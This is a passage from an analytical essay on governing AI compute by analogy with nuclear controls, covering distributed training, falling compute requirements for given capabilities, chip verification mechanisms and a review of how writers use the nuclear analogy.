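Most inspection plans assume that a large training run takes place in one or a few data centers. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected over the ordinary internet. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so watching network traffic would have revealed little. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees enough of it to report.

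Ansari relays an argument by Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI compute is "just distributed computing," and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This is persuasive for modest models. Spreading a training run across many sites hides the chips but does not reduce the number required. At the rate assumed earlier for GPT-3, repeating that run in 100 days takes about 330 A100s, which a developer could hide in six sites of 64 chips. Repeating Grok 4's run would take more than 8,000 such sites, and the developer would have to buy, power and coordinate them all without anyone involved revealing the project.

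*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size. Either would make secret distributed training harder but would require inspectors to visit many more people.

### Capability from running a model

Limits on training compute also assume that a model's abilities are mostly fixed when training ends. This assumption was more accurate before reasoning models, which give better answers when they work for longer or choose the best of many attempts. A model trained below the limit might therefore become dangerous when someone runs it on enough chips.

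This objection weakens the case for rules about training more than the case for controlling chips. Very long reasoning or thousands of attempts require a lot of hardware, which may already be in a monitored data center. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that if computing resources cannot keep growing, the growth of AI labor will be limited by how quickly models become more efficient to run. Someone who controls chips would therefore have some influence over how widely people use a model as well as who trains it. But inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous use from the ordinary use of a billion people, and Ansari found almost no research on how to do so.

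### The shrinking requirement

Suppose that training a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that better methods cut this to a third each year. After four years it would take

10²⁶ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If each dollar also buys 1.4 times more chip performance every year, the cost falls by a factor of

3⁴ × 1.4⁴ ≈ 81 × 3.8 ≈ 310.

A training run that cost $100 million would cost about $320,000. The breakout time for the owner of 100,000 H100s would fall from 33 days to about ten hours.

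Both rates now look low. In Epoch AI's chip data, performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, then estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given score had fallen. Their central estimate was sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In February 2026 Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two- and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit behind *The Closing Window*, estimated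 16- to 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using only models from 2023 to 2025.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | FLOP needed after four years | Fall in cost if chips improve 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400-fold |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 7.7 × 10²² | 6,400-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 1.0 × 10²² | 49,000-fold |
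| 16-fold | MIRI, low estimate | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 320,000-fold |

The lower rows are hard to believe as forecasts. If the compute needed for the run fell 60-fold a year, it would drop within four years to about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly what researchers used to demonstrate the Transformer in 2017. A rate measured over two years of rapid change may not last for four. Models can also improve more on tests than at real work.

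Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. According to Ho's account of the results, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from leading developers moving to a scale where existing ideas work better. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight, which is a 13-fold gain over four years instead of a 64-fold one.

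This is mildly good news for control, because an authority would have the most trouble finding small developers. But the experiments behind this finding used far less compute than frontier models do. Ho also suspects that better training data explains much of the progress, and small developers can use good data once somebody publishes it.

### What physics fixes

The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb has changed little by comparison. Whether a piece of plutonium can explode depends on how readily its nuclei split, how many neutrons they release and how densely they are packed. Designers can use less plutonium by compressing it and surrounding it with a neutron reflector, but only up to a point. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium in 1945, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still uses 8 kilograms as its significant quantity. If the requirement had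 fallen threefold each year, 8 kilograms would have become about 100 grams after four years and about one gram after eight, and inspectors would have had to guard laboratory samples.

Enrichment got much cheaper, as the shift from the 44-acre plant at Oak Ridge to Kemp's cafeteria shows. But centrifuges only reduced the cost of each unit of separative work, and a bomb still takes about 5,000 units. In AI, better chips reduce the cost of each operation, and better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed.

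### Buying time

Sastry and colleagues accept that many controls on compute will weaken as the compute needed for a given ability falls. They suggest that policy may determine when and to whom an ability spreads, rather than whether it spreads. The delay depends on how fast the requirement falls. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match a given ability after about four years if the requirement falls to a third of its level each year, but after two years if it falls to a tenth.

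They want the leaders to use that time to build defenses. A government might, for instance, use the best models to find and fix flaws in important software before weaker developers can train models to exploit them. Two years could be enough for that, but probably not to prepare every country for an engineered disease. The nuclear controls also bought time, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall in a comparable way.

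AI Frontiers adds that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This weakens the case for keeping AI from everyone else but strengthens the case for delay. If an AI system two years behind the frontier is worth much less than the latest one, delaying a rival by two years is useful. But the older system may still be good enough for a particular dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen.

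A longer delay requires repeatedly tightening the rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". Governments would ban training above a certain amount of compute, and an expert panel would revise the limit whenever a model reached the same performance with less compute. Each reduction in the limit would bring more developers under the rules and require more inspections.

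*The Closing Window* proposes slowing the erosion of chip limits by restricting research that makes training more efficient. Officials might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. A lasting limit on chips would then also require some control over algorithms and talent, although people had turned to chips because those two inputs seemed so hard to control. That control would become harder still as AI systems took over more of the research, since inspectors cannot usefully interview a model that its developer can retrain.

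### What inspectors could use today

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips were being used for something else. Locating the chips is easier than verifying how they are used.

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor chips, verify claims about their use or enforce limits on them. Inspectors could already visit data centers and use cloud companies' billing records. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to fool it. A treaty between rivals would also need chips that count their own operations and a reliable way to prove what a training run did (the problem Shavit left open), but neither was ready.

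The proposed chip changes seem small. One design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across an H100, using less than 1% of its area. But no working prototype existed, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centers. He thinks that by about 2032, or 2036 on a more hopeful view, chip production could become too widespread for governments to impose such designs. These dates rest on his own reading of the literature rather than a survey of engineers, so they are best taken as a warning that the schedule is tight.

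Ansari also thinks critics demand too much when they expect tamper-proof chips. A government with a specialized laboratory could alter the circuits of a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Tampering would only need to leave marks that inspectors could find later, which is how nuclear seals work. He considers a hidden flaw inserted at the factory a greater danger, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

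### Hatz's review

Nearly everyone in this debate, including those who defend the comparison, agrees that chips differ from uranium in important ways. Hatz asked whether these differences make the comparison useless. She searched academic databases and the web for works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and sorted the 43 she selected by subject: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

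She found that writers often used the nuclear case in ways that did not require it to resemble AI closely. They borrowed concepts from it to describe rivalry between states. They also used it to discuss bold ideas, such as an international monopoly, without seeming absurd, because governments had once seriously considered them. And they drew warnings from it, including cases where a nuclear policy would clearly fail for AI. On this view, one benefit of the comparison is learning that inspectors cannot find chips by their radiation.

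Hatz's method somewhat favors this conclusion. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, or that made no recommendations for AI, so some writers who rejected the comparison outright would not appear. A comparison can also help people think while leading them to overestimate how well a control would work.

One warning she describes is mainly political. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal that grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. One study in her review attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would cement American nuclear dominance. China could view an American proposal to count the world's chips similarly.
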